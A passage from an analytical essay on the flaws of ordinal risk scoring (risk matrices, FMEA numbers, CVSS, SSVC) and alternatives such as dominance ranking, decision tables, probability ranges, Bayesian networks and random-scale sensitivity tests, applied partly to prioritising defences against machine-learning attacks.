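Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the categories. The ranking changed with the widths except when higher scores meant worse consequences, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in an oil-industry journal. They wanted to calculate how much each published matrix distorted the underlying quantities, but none of the 30 papers gave enough numbers. They also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

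### Risk priority numbers

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways a product or process could go wrong. They grade each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three grades to get a risk priority number.

The 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different numbers. Twenty-four combinations give 60, including a severity of 10 with an occurrence of 1 and a severity of 1 with an occurrence of 10, if both have a detection grade of 6. A rare failure that might kill someone can therefore get the same number as a frequent nuisance. The values are also unevenly spread, with only 17 of the 120 above 500 and none between 900 and 1,000.

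In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the faults of these numbers but use them to compare three ways of checking proton therapy, which treats tumours with a beam of protons. Experts graded 44 possible failures, first with no checks on individual patients' treatments and then with each method. Analysing the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements cut it by 34.7%, and an independent dose calculation cut it by 8.5%.

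Emert and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying ordinal grades has no formal justification and that errors in the grades compound. They cite a study in which the numbers varied by a factor of ten, even among experienced assessors. They argue that the score only has to rise as risk rises, provided that the experts apply the same grading rules throughout and readers look at broad patterns instead of single failures.

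Those conditions make the comparison fairer, but they don't justify percentage reductions. Suppose one method lowers a grade from 9 to 6 for one failure, another lowers a grade from 5 to 3 for a second failure, and all other grades are 1. The first method removes 3 points and the second removes 2. If the 9 were replaced with a 7, the order of the grades would stay the same, but the first method would remove only 1 point, fewer than the second.

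The ranking of log files above measurements could therefore depend on the numbering. The gap between either of these and the dose calculation is much larger, so it is more likely to hold under a different numbering, though only a recalculation could confirm that. Emert and colleagues recommend combining the methods because each catches different failures, and that advice depends less on the exact scores.

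### Severity and actual exploitation

CVSS scores are easier to compare with real attacks, because public databases list many thousands of flaws. But FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says the scores measure severity and organisations shouldn't use them to measure risk. The base score describes properties of a flaw that stay constant. Whether anyone exploits the flaw also depends on who runs the software, what an attacker could gain and whether a working tool exists.

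A score can track exploitation and still be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. In an invented example, attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 flaws, and 15 of those 20 are among the 500 rated High or Critical. The exploitation rate is 3% in that group and 1% in the rest. But if the High and Critical flaws were fixed first, 97% of those repairs would fix flaws that nobody exploited, and a quarter of the exploited flaws would have to wait.

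Wunder and colleagues describe two studies that point to weaknesses in the scores. One found that most flaws published between 1999 and 2009 had medium scores under CVSS version 2, which made them hard to prioritise. The other looked at 40 flaws, focusing on those with heavy media coverage, and found that most of these had lower scores than expected. However, heavy media coverage doesn't mean a flaw was exploited, and a sample of famous flaws can't show how many obscure ones are scored too high.

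### Few recorded attacks on machine learning

For machine learning, the list of real attacks is far shorter. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS and removed those that lacked a detailed outside account or relied only on human effort. They then added well-known research that claimed to be realistic and ended up with eight cases.

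Even these cases include few attacks by criminals. Researchers built a hat that hides its wearer from face recognition, copied a translation model and fooled a system that identifies speakers by voice. Others got past a spam filter and an antivirus product, and the vendors learned of the weaknesses through disclosure. A face-recognition company left its code and training data exposed, which made attacks possible.

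The clearest criminal case is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The attackers used stolen photographs and fake video to pass a face-recognition check and obtained $77 million. In the remaining case, Google accused Microsoft's search engine of copying its results, which Microsoft denied.

Eight cases are too few to validate a ranking of FRAME's nearly 80 attacks, especially without a count of failed attempts. Raff and colleagues suggest that real cases are rare because the attacks are difficult, but poor detection could also explain it. In a 2020 survey they cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust, and companies with no one working on the problem may not notice an attack.

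In place of frequencies, Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which attacks an average company should worry about:

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| **Extracting data or the model** | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| **Evasion** | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that other tools can deal with the attack without a more robust model. They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to mislead a model could change the patient's record instead.

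The top two attacks in the O-RAN ranking, white-box poisoning and white-box evasion, are both in the Impractical column. FRAME more often ranks black-box evasion first, which fits the table better. But this compares one set of expert judgements with another, and Raff and colleagues stress that their categories may not suit a particular company. They make exceptions for products whose models customers can take apart, and they consider governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models especially at risk.

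They also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If every mistake costs the same, all attacks succeed against the ordinary model and the robust model resists them, the robust model pays off when:

> loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model's accuracy can be only about a hundredth of a percentage point lower than the non-robust model's. Extra training costs would raise the required accuracy, while attacks that cost more than ordinary mistakes would lower it.

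A capability score can't show what share of inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions by hand to put an upper limit on that share. If a company checked 3,000 random predictions and found no attacks, it could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of inputs, provided that the reviewers could recognise them.

### The evidence for structured scoring

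Supporters of structured scoring need only show that it improves on what organisations would do without it, not that it is accurate. Cox compared risk matrices with a coin toss and with an exact calculation of risk, but the usual alternative is a group of people arguing from experience. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a well-run workshop and present them clearly. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of CVSS users considered the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

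These are opinions about convenience. Dawes's finding that simple sums can predict better than expert judges is stronger evidence. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) accepts this for linear scoring models, provided that someone checks the predictions against what happens.

Neither argument applies to multiplied capability grades that nobody has compared with outcomes. Attack tests could provide some of this evidence without waiting for real attacks. An organisation could have one group rank attacks using the questionnaire and another rank them using only a description of the system, then pay testers to attempt a sample of the attacks. If the questionnaire helps, the first group's ranking should predict better than the second's which attempts succeed and how much work they take.

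## Methods that avoid or repair the problem

An organisation can respond to these faults in three ways. It can keep the grades without converting them to numbers, but then it can't always rank one attack above another. It can replace the grades with probabilities, but the evidence for them may be missing. Or it can keep the usual scores and publish how much the ranking depends on the chosen numbers, which reveals a weak ranking but doesn't improve it.

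### Ranking only what the grades settle

Dominance ranks one attack above another only if the first is at least as easy on every capability. CERT/CC's *Decision Points are Ordered Sets* applies this idea to two questions, each with three ordered answers. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws.) The nine possible combinations of answers form 36 pairs, and dominance ranks 27 of them. It leaves the other nine pairs unranked because one combination is higher on the first question and lower on the second.

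Four invented attacks show what an operator would get from this method:

| Attack | Access to the training data | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Very Easy | Easy |
| B | Easy | Medium |
| C | Hard | Very Easy |
| D | Hard | Hard |

A ranks above B, and A, B and C all rank above D. C can't be ranked against A or B, so an operator who can defend against only one attack has to choose between A and C on other grounds. If the two questions share a scale, so that Hard access is as difficult as Hard knowledge, A also ranks above C and becomes the clear first choice, but B and C remain unranked relative to each other.

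### From grades to actions

A decision table avoids scores by assigning an action to each combination of grades. One for software flaws is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The version that CISA (2022) published for government and critical infrastructure has four questions:

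| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence; public proof of concept; active exploitation |
| Can attackers reliably automate exploitation? | No; yes |
| How much control does the flaw give them? | Partial; total |
| How much could it affect essential services and public well-being? | Low; medium; high |

Of the 36 possible combinations of these answers, 18 lead to Track (fix the flaw on the normal schedule), 4 to Track* (the same schedule with closer monitoring), 10 to Attend (fix it sooner than usual) and 4 to Act (fix it as soon as possible).

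The table can make one answer matter only in combination with others. If the effect on services and the public is low, the action is Track, or Attend if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and can automate the attack. Whether the flaw gives partial or total control makes no difference in those rows. A weighted average would add the same amount for total control whatever the other answers were.

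CISA's definitions also deal with some of the problems of combining steps. An analyst answers No to the question about automation if one effective barrier stops any of the first four stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to exploitation. The hardest step therefore decides the answer. But the answer becomes Yes if another unpatched flaw gets the attacker past the barrier, so the analyst has to consider the steps together.

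SSVC has no questions about machine learning, but an operator could write a similar table for it. This invented one uses the hardest capability an attack requires and the harm it would do:

| Hardest capability | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy or Easy | Monitor | Fix in the next release | Fix now |
| Medium | Accept | Monitor | Fix in the next release |
| Hard or Very Hard | Accept | Accept | Monitor |

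For example, suppose attacks P and Q both have a high impact. P has one Very Easy and one Hard requirement, and Q has two Medium ones. The operator would monitor P and fix Q in the next release. The operator can choose these responses without specifying how far Hard is from Medium, but someone has to decide that a Hard requirement is reason enough to wait.

CERT/CC considers it legitimate for teams to label the same combination differently according to their appetite for risk. One team might schedule the fix for the next routine update, while another makes a special update for it. The table at least shows which row they disagree on.

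Tables grow quickly as questions are added, however. The O-RAN method lists ten requirements for white-box poisoning, and a table for ten questions with five grades each would need almost 9.8 million rows. Designers can keep tables small by combining a few answers at a time. CISA does this for its fourth question, whose answer comes from a separate three-by-three table.

### Agreement on ordinal answers

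Leaving out the numbers doesn't make assessors agree. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, describe a test of an early version of SSVC in which six analysts assessed nine flaws. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Question or result | Kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.807 |
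| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.480 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 0.257 |
| Effect on the organisation's mission | 0.146 |
| Effect on safety | 0.122 |
| Recommended action for those who install patches | 0.295 |
| Recommended action for those who write patches | 0.226 |

The analysts agreed most on exploitation, where they could look for a published tool or a report of an attack, and least on mission and safety, which depend on the organisation. Kappa counts a one-step difference as a complete disagreement, so it understates how close some answers were. But five of the six analysts had also helped write the scheme, and they had already met to discuss their differences, so outsiders would probably have agreed less. Spring and colleagues dropped the question about a product's value and rewrote several definitions, but did not repeat the test.

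Huang and colleagues had a second person score the security controls of two of their open-source AI projects from the same files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. This conclusion is probably too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher score. Under the scoring rules, a single 0 for a mandatory control can raise an attack technique to the highest feasibility level.

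### CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 replaced the product of weights in version 3.1 with a ranking by experts. The factors allow about 15 million combinations of grades, too many to compare, so the working group sorted them into 270 sets (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide*, 2023).

Rules about order define the sets. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* tabulates the rule for attack vector, privileges required and user interaction. A flaw gets the top level only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, with no account and no help from a user. It gets the bottom level if the attacker needs physical access or if none of the three factors has its easiest grade. All other flaws get the middle level.

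Experts then compared the sets, and the group turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which rates chess players from the results of their games. In the usual chess version, the difference in points between A and B predicts how often A will win:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If software flaw A leads flaw B by 100 points, an expert should judge A to be more severe about 64% of the time. The points therefore measure how consistently experts judge A to be more severe, rather than how much more severe it is. If every expert thought A was only very slightly more severe than B, A would still have a large lead.

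The group returned to convention when it converted the ranking to a score from 0 to 10. Five members each marked the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the group averaged their choices. It then fitted the sets into the score ranges from version 3, so that Critical still starts at 9.0, and put sets with similar Elo points together. It also made small adjustments so that changing any grade moves the score by at least 0.1. An organisation that averages the final scores, or multiplies them by the value of a server, is again using gaps between scores that partly reflect the need to match an older scale.

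The old formula may have reproduced expert opinion fairly well. NIST compared version 3 scores with the closest scores that fully matched the recorded opinions of CVSS's maintainers, and the average distance was 0.13 points, within the 0.5 allowed by the specification. This supports the formula as a summary of those experts' opinions, but it doesn't show whether attackers agree with them.

CERT/CC goes further than FIRST and drops the numerical score. Its tables convert the grades into six intermediate levels, and those levels into a severity rating such as High. CERT/CC reports that this rating matches the official calculator's and concludes that setting priorities doesn't require a numerical score. The ratings can match for every flaw only if FIRST's small adjustments never move a score across a severity boundary, and FIRST's description doesn't guarantee that.

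Huang and colleagues also go back to using numbers when they summarise a project. They multiply each technique's feasibility level by its impact level and add the results for all 54 techniques. They call this total a heuristic. Their five projects rank the same way under any numbering that keeps the feasibility levels in order, because a project with a higher total also has at least as many techniques at or above each level.

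Comparisons of how much projects improved are less reliable. When Huang and colleagues simulated the same set of stronger controls in every project, the total fell by 42 for Ultralytics and by 38 for TorchServe. TorchServe would have improved more than Ultralytics if the step from level 2 to level 3 counted more than three times as much as the step from level 1 to level 2.

### How likely attackers are to have a capability

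The alternative is to give the numbers a meaning that justifies multiplying them. An early attempt comes from ben Othmane, Ranchal and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating Attacker Capabilities in Risk Estimation and Mitigation*, who worked at Fraunhofer SIT in Darmstadt and Purdue University. They separate how hard an attack is from how likely potential attackers are to have the access it requires. Experts grade the second part from 0 to 4, and in the worked examples a grade of 4 becomes a likelihood of 0.8, 3 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.2 and 1 becomes 0.01. The formulas are:

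> ease = capability likelihood × sum of five scores for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment
>
> risk = ease × frequency × severity

If an attack needs several capabilities together, the method multiplies their likelihoods. If any one of several will do, it uses the route with the highest ease. An intruder could join a video meeting uninvited in three ways:

| Capability | Likelihood | Sum of the five scores | Ease |
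|---|---|---|---|
| Find a station that answers calls automatically | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| Reach a station remotely and change its software | 0.2 | 27 | 5.4 |
| Modify a station's hardware | 0.01 | 27 | 0.27 |

With a frequency of 1 and a severity of 11, the risk is 24 × 11 = 264. If the operator stops the stations from replying to strangers' probes, the first route disappears and the risk falls to 5.4 × 11 = 59.4. Removing a necessary capability therefore lowers the risk a lot, as it should. In the O-RAN method, by contrast, even perfect data validation would barely lower the top score.

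Multiplying the likelihoods of capabilities that an attacker needs together assumes that the capabilities are independent. None of the worked examples tests this assumption, because every threat in them needs only one capability at a time. The formula also still adds five grades, so only one part of it looks like a probability.

The likelihoods assigned to attacker capabilities are also uncertain. The worked example gives a likelihood of 0.01 for modifying the video system's hardware and 0.8 for finding a station that answers automatically, which makes the second capability 80 times as likely as the first. When ben Othmane and colleagues asked six experts about the same system, the average likelihoods were 0.31 and 0.42, which makes the second only about 1.4 times as likely.

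The experiments were meant to show that thinking about capabilities makes experts less uncertain. Average uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 4.60 to 2.29 for the video system, and from 5.20 to 2.23 when nine experts assessed a connected car. But multiplying by a likelihood below 1 shrinks the estimates as well as their spread. The average estimate for the video system fell from 17.5 to 8.1, so uncertainty rose from 26% to 28% of the estimate. For the car it fell from 27% to 23%, a much smaller drop than in the standard deviation.

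The published uncertainties also seem too low. For an attack that falsifies a car's speedometer, the average estimate of 9.43 and a capability likelihood of 0.46 imply that the five scores sum to about 20.5. The experts' estimates of that likelihood had a standard deviation of at least 0.21. By the paper's formula, this disagreement alone contributes 20.5 × 0.21 = 4.3 to the uncertainty, yet the published total is 2.30.

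### Ranges instead of single values

Giving a range lets an expert show how uncertain an estimate is, whereas a single probability could rest on 50 tests or on a guess. The assessor asks for a low and a high value that the expert is 90% sure the true value lies between. *Anticipating Adversary Cost* (Derbyshire, 2022) uses ranges for the time and money an attacker would spend, and works through an attack that starts with a malicious email attachment and continues with the misuse of login credentials. Hours and pounds suit this approach because both are on ratio scales.

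When experts give ranges, assessors can check how often those ranges contain the right answer. If an expert's 90% ranges contain it only half the time, they are too narrow. For single probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. If testers attempt an attack ten times and succeed three times, a forecaster who gave each attempt a probability of 0.3 scores 0.21, and one who gave 0.8 scores 0.46. An organisation can then give more weight to the forecasters who have done well.

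The assessor can combine ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Suppose a poisoning attack has two steps. The expert estimates a 20% to 60% chance that the attacker gets false records into the training data and, if that works, a 10% to 50% chance that the records change the model as intended. For simplicity, the assessor treats these limits as absolute and every value between them as equally likely.

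The program draws one value from each range, say 0.35 and 0.22, and multiplies them to get 0.077. It repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the results. The middle result is about 0.11, the 500th from the bottom is about 0.04 and the 500th from the top is about 0.23. The assessor can report that an attempt would succeed about 11% of the time, with a 90% range of 4% to 23%. The assessor needs a separate range for how often anyone will make an attempt.

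The two estimates may share an error, because an expert who overrates the attacker's skill will probably set both values too high. If the two values always rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to between 3% and 28%.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Recent work on AI-assisted cyberattacks uses Bayesian networks to handle such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors feeding into it. Suppose an operator's data checks have a 0.3 chance of being weak, and each of two attack steps succeeds with probability 0.9 if the checks are weak and 0.1 if they are strong. Each step then has a 0.34 chance of success, and multiplying 0.34 by itself gives a 0.12 chance that both succeed. A Bayesian network calculates this chance separately for weak and strong checks and weights each result by its probability, which gives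 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, about twice as much.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates a baseline risk without AI for each attack scenario, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI changes each risk factor, using inputs that include results on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI systems' hacking skills. Human experts and language models both estimate what those results imply. The risk model samples from a Bayesian network to calculate the increase in expected harm, the uncertainty in total risk and the share of that uncertainty that each factor contributes. An assessor can use those shares, which a single risk score doesn't provide, to decide which factor to study next.

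*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using the same kind of network to set limits on acceptable risk. AI developers have written voluntary frameworks with thresholds for dangerous hacking ability, and a network could connect those thresholds to evidence from benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. However, once an AI system gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, further progress no longer changes the network's estimate.

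### Whether the numbers are false precision

Spring and colleagues reject this approach for software flaws. They argue that numbers are useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that neither condition holds for software flaws. A flaw's danger also depends on the system around it, so data about one flaw may be of little use in assessing another. They consider Bayesian networks transparent and explainable but rule them out because the inputs and outputs are numbers instead of grades and decisions. The lack of data is an even stronger objection for poisoning and model extraction, which have far fewer recorded attacks.

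The usual reply is that a range shows how uncertain an expert is, which a grade does not. An expert who knows almost nothing about a step can answer "between 1% and 60%", and the final range will be wide. If asked for a grade, the same expert might pick Medium, and readers could not distinguish it from a Medium based on a year of testing. The disagreement over modifying the video station's hardware is visible only because the estimates were numbers. Someone wrote down 0.01, while the experts' answers averaged 0.31.

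One of Spring and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. CVSS scores are accurate to within about half a point, so they calculate that a flaw scored at 8.9 has roughly a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. They want decisions to avoid such overlaps. But an analyst who hesitates between two SSVC answers has the same kind of doubt, and the table assigns a definite action to whichever answer they choose.

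Simulating attacks with ranges instead of grades depends on experts giving honest ranges. A narrow range based on a guess is worse than a grade, because it looks like a measurement. Honest ranges will often be so wide that they overlap, and then an operator can't tell from the simulation which attack is more dangerous. That result is fair, but it may disappoint an operator who wanted a ranked list.

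### Testing a ranking on random scales

An organisation that already uses a scoring tool can keep it and test how much its rankings depend on the numbers assigned to each grade. A program draws five random numbers between 0 and 1 and assigns them in order to the five grades, from Very Hard (lowest) to Very Easy (highest). It recalculates every score, records the order of the attacks and repeats the process with new numbers. For each pair of attacks, it then reports the share of draws in which one ranks above the other.

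For attack P, with its Very Easy and Hard requirements, and attack Q, with its two Medium ones, the answer doesn't need a computer. P has the higher average when

> (Very Easy + Hard) / 2 > Medium

so Medium has to lie in the lower half of the stretch between Hard and Very Easy. Two of the five random numbers fall inside that stretch, and the lower one is Medium. Each is equally likely to land anywhere in the stretch, independently of the other. Medium is in the upper half only if both numbers are, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. P therefore has the higher average in exactly three-quarters of draws.

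Similar calculations give the shares for other rules and other pairs:

| Comparison | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy and Hard above two Medium | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| Very Easy and Very Hard above Medium and Hard | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Very Easy and Medium above two Easy | 50% | 43% | 0% |

A share of 100% or 0% means that the order follows from the grades and the combining rule, whatever numbers the designer chooses. A share near 50% means that the choice of numbers decided the order. With 10,000 draws, a simulated share will usually be within one percentage point of the exact value.

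The test also works on published rankings. In the O-RAN results for traffic steering, white-box resource exhaustion ranks third, with a risk score of 5.50 and a High impact, and evasion through a substitute model ranks fourth, with a score of 5.26 and a Very High impact. If the likelihood and effectiveness scores stay fixed, this order holds as long as the number assigned to High is more than about 76% of the number assigned to Very High.

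In a random draw, High is the largest of the four numbers below Very High, so it falls short only if all four do. The probability of that is 0.76⁴, or about 0.34, so the published order holds in about 66% of draws. White-box poisoning ranks above white-box evasion in every draw because they have the same impact grade and effectiveness.

A report could state that resource exhaustion ranks above evasion through a substitute model on the tool's scale and in 66% of random scales for impact. It should also state which numbers the program varied and whether all questions shared one scale. If the program draws a separate scale for each question, the share for P and Q rises from 75% to 78%. For a long list of attacks, each attack's range of ranks across the draws is easier to read than a share for every pair.

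The shares depend on how the program draws the numbers, so they are not probabilities that one attack really is easier. Nothing about attackers makes evenly spread random numbers the right choice. Comparing two products gives the same result as comparing the averages of their factors' logarithms, so the fall from 75% to 60% for P and Q also shows how the result for averages can change when the program draws the numbers differently. Good anchors can make the choice of numbers less arbitrary. If an assessor can show that the step from Hard to Medium is no wider than the step from Medium to Easy, the program can discard every scale that breaks this condition, and P then has the higher average in all the remaining draws.

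Assumptions other than the numbers also need to be varied. Huang and colleagues first made every control mandatory, then tried the opposite policy, in which any relevant control could replace any other. The simulated improvements cut the projects' totals by 10% to 23% under the second policy, compared with 7% to 18% under the first. They suggest trying a policy on a few typical projects first and treating it as too strict if, in most of those projects, more than about 90% of techniques are rated at the highest level.

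A stable ranking can still be wrong, because every draw uses the same combining rule. If the tool averages scores, adding a Very Easy requirement to an attack that already has a harder one would raise the attack's score in every draw.
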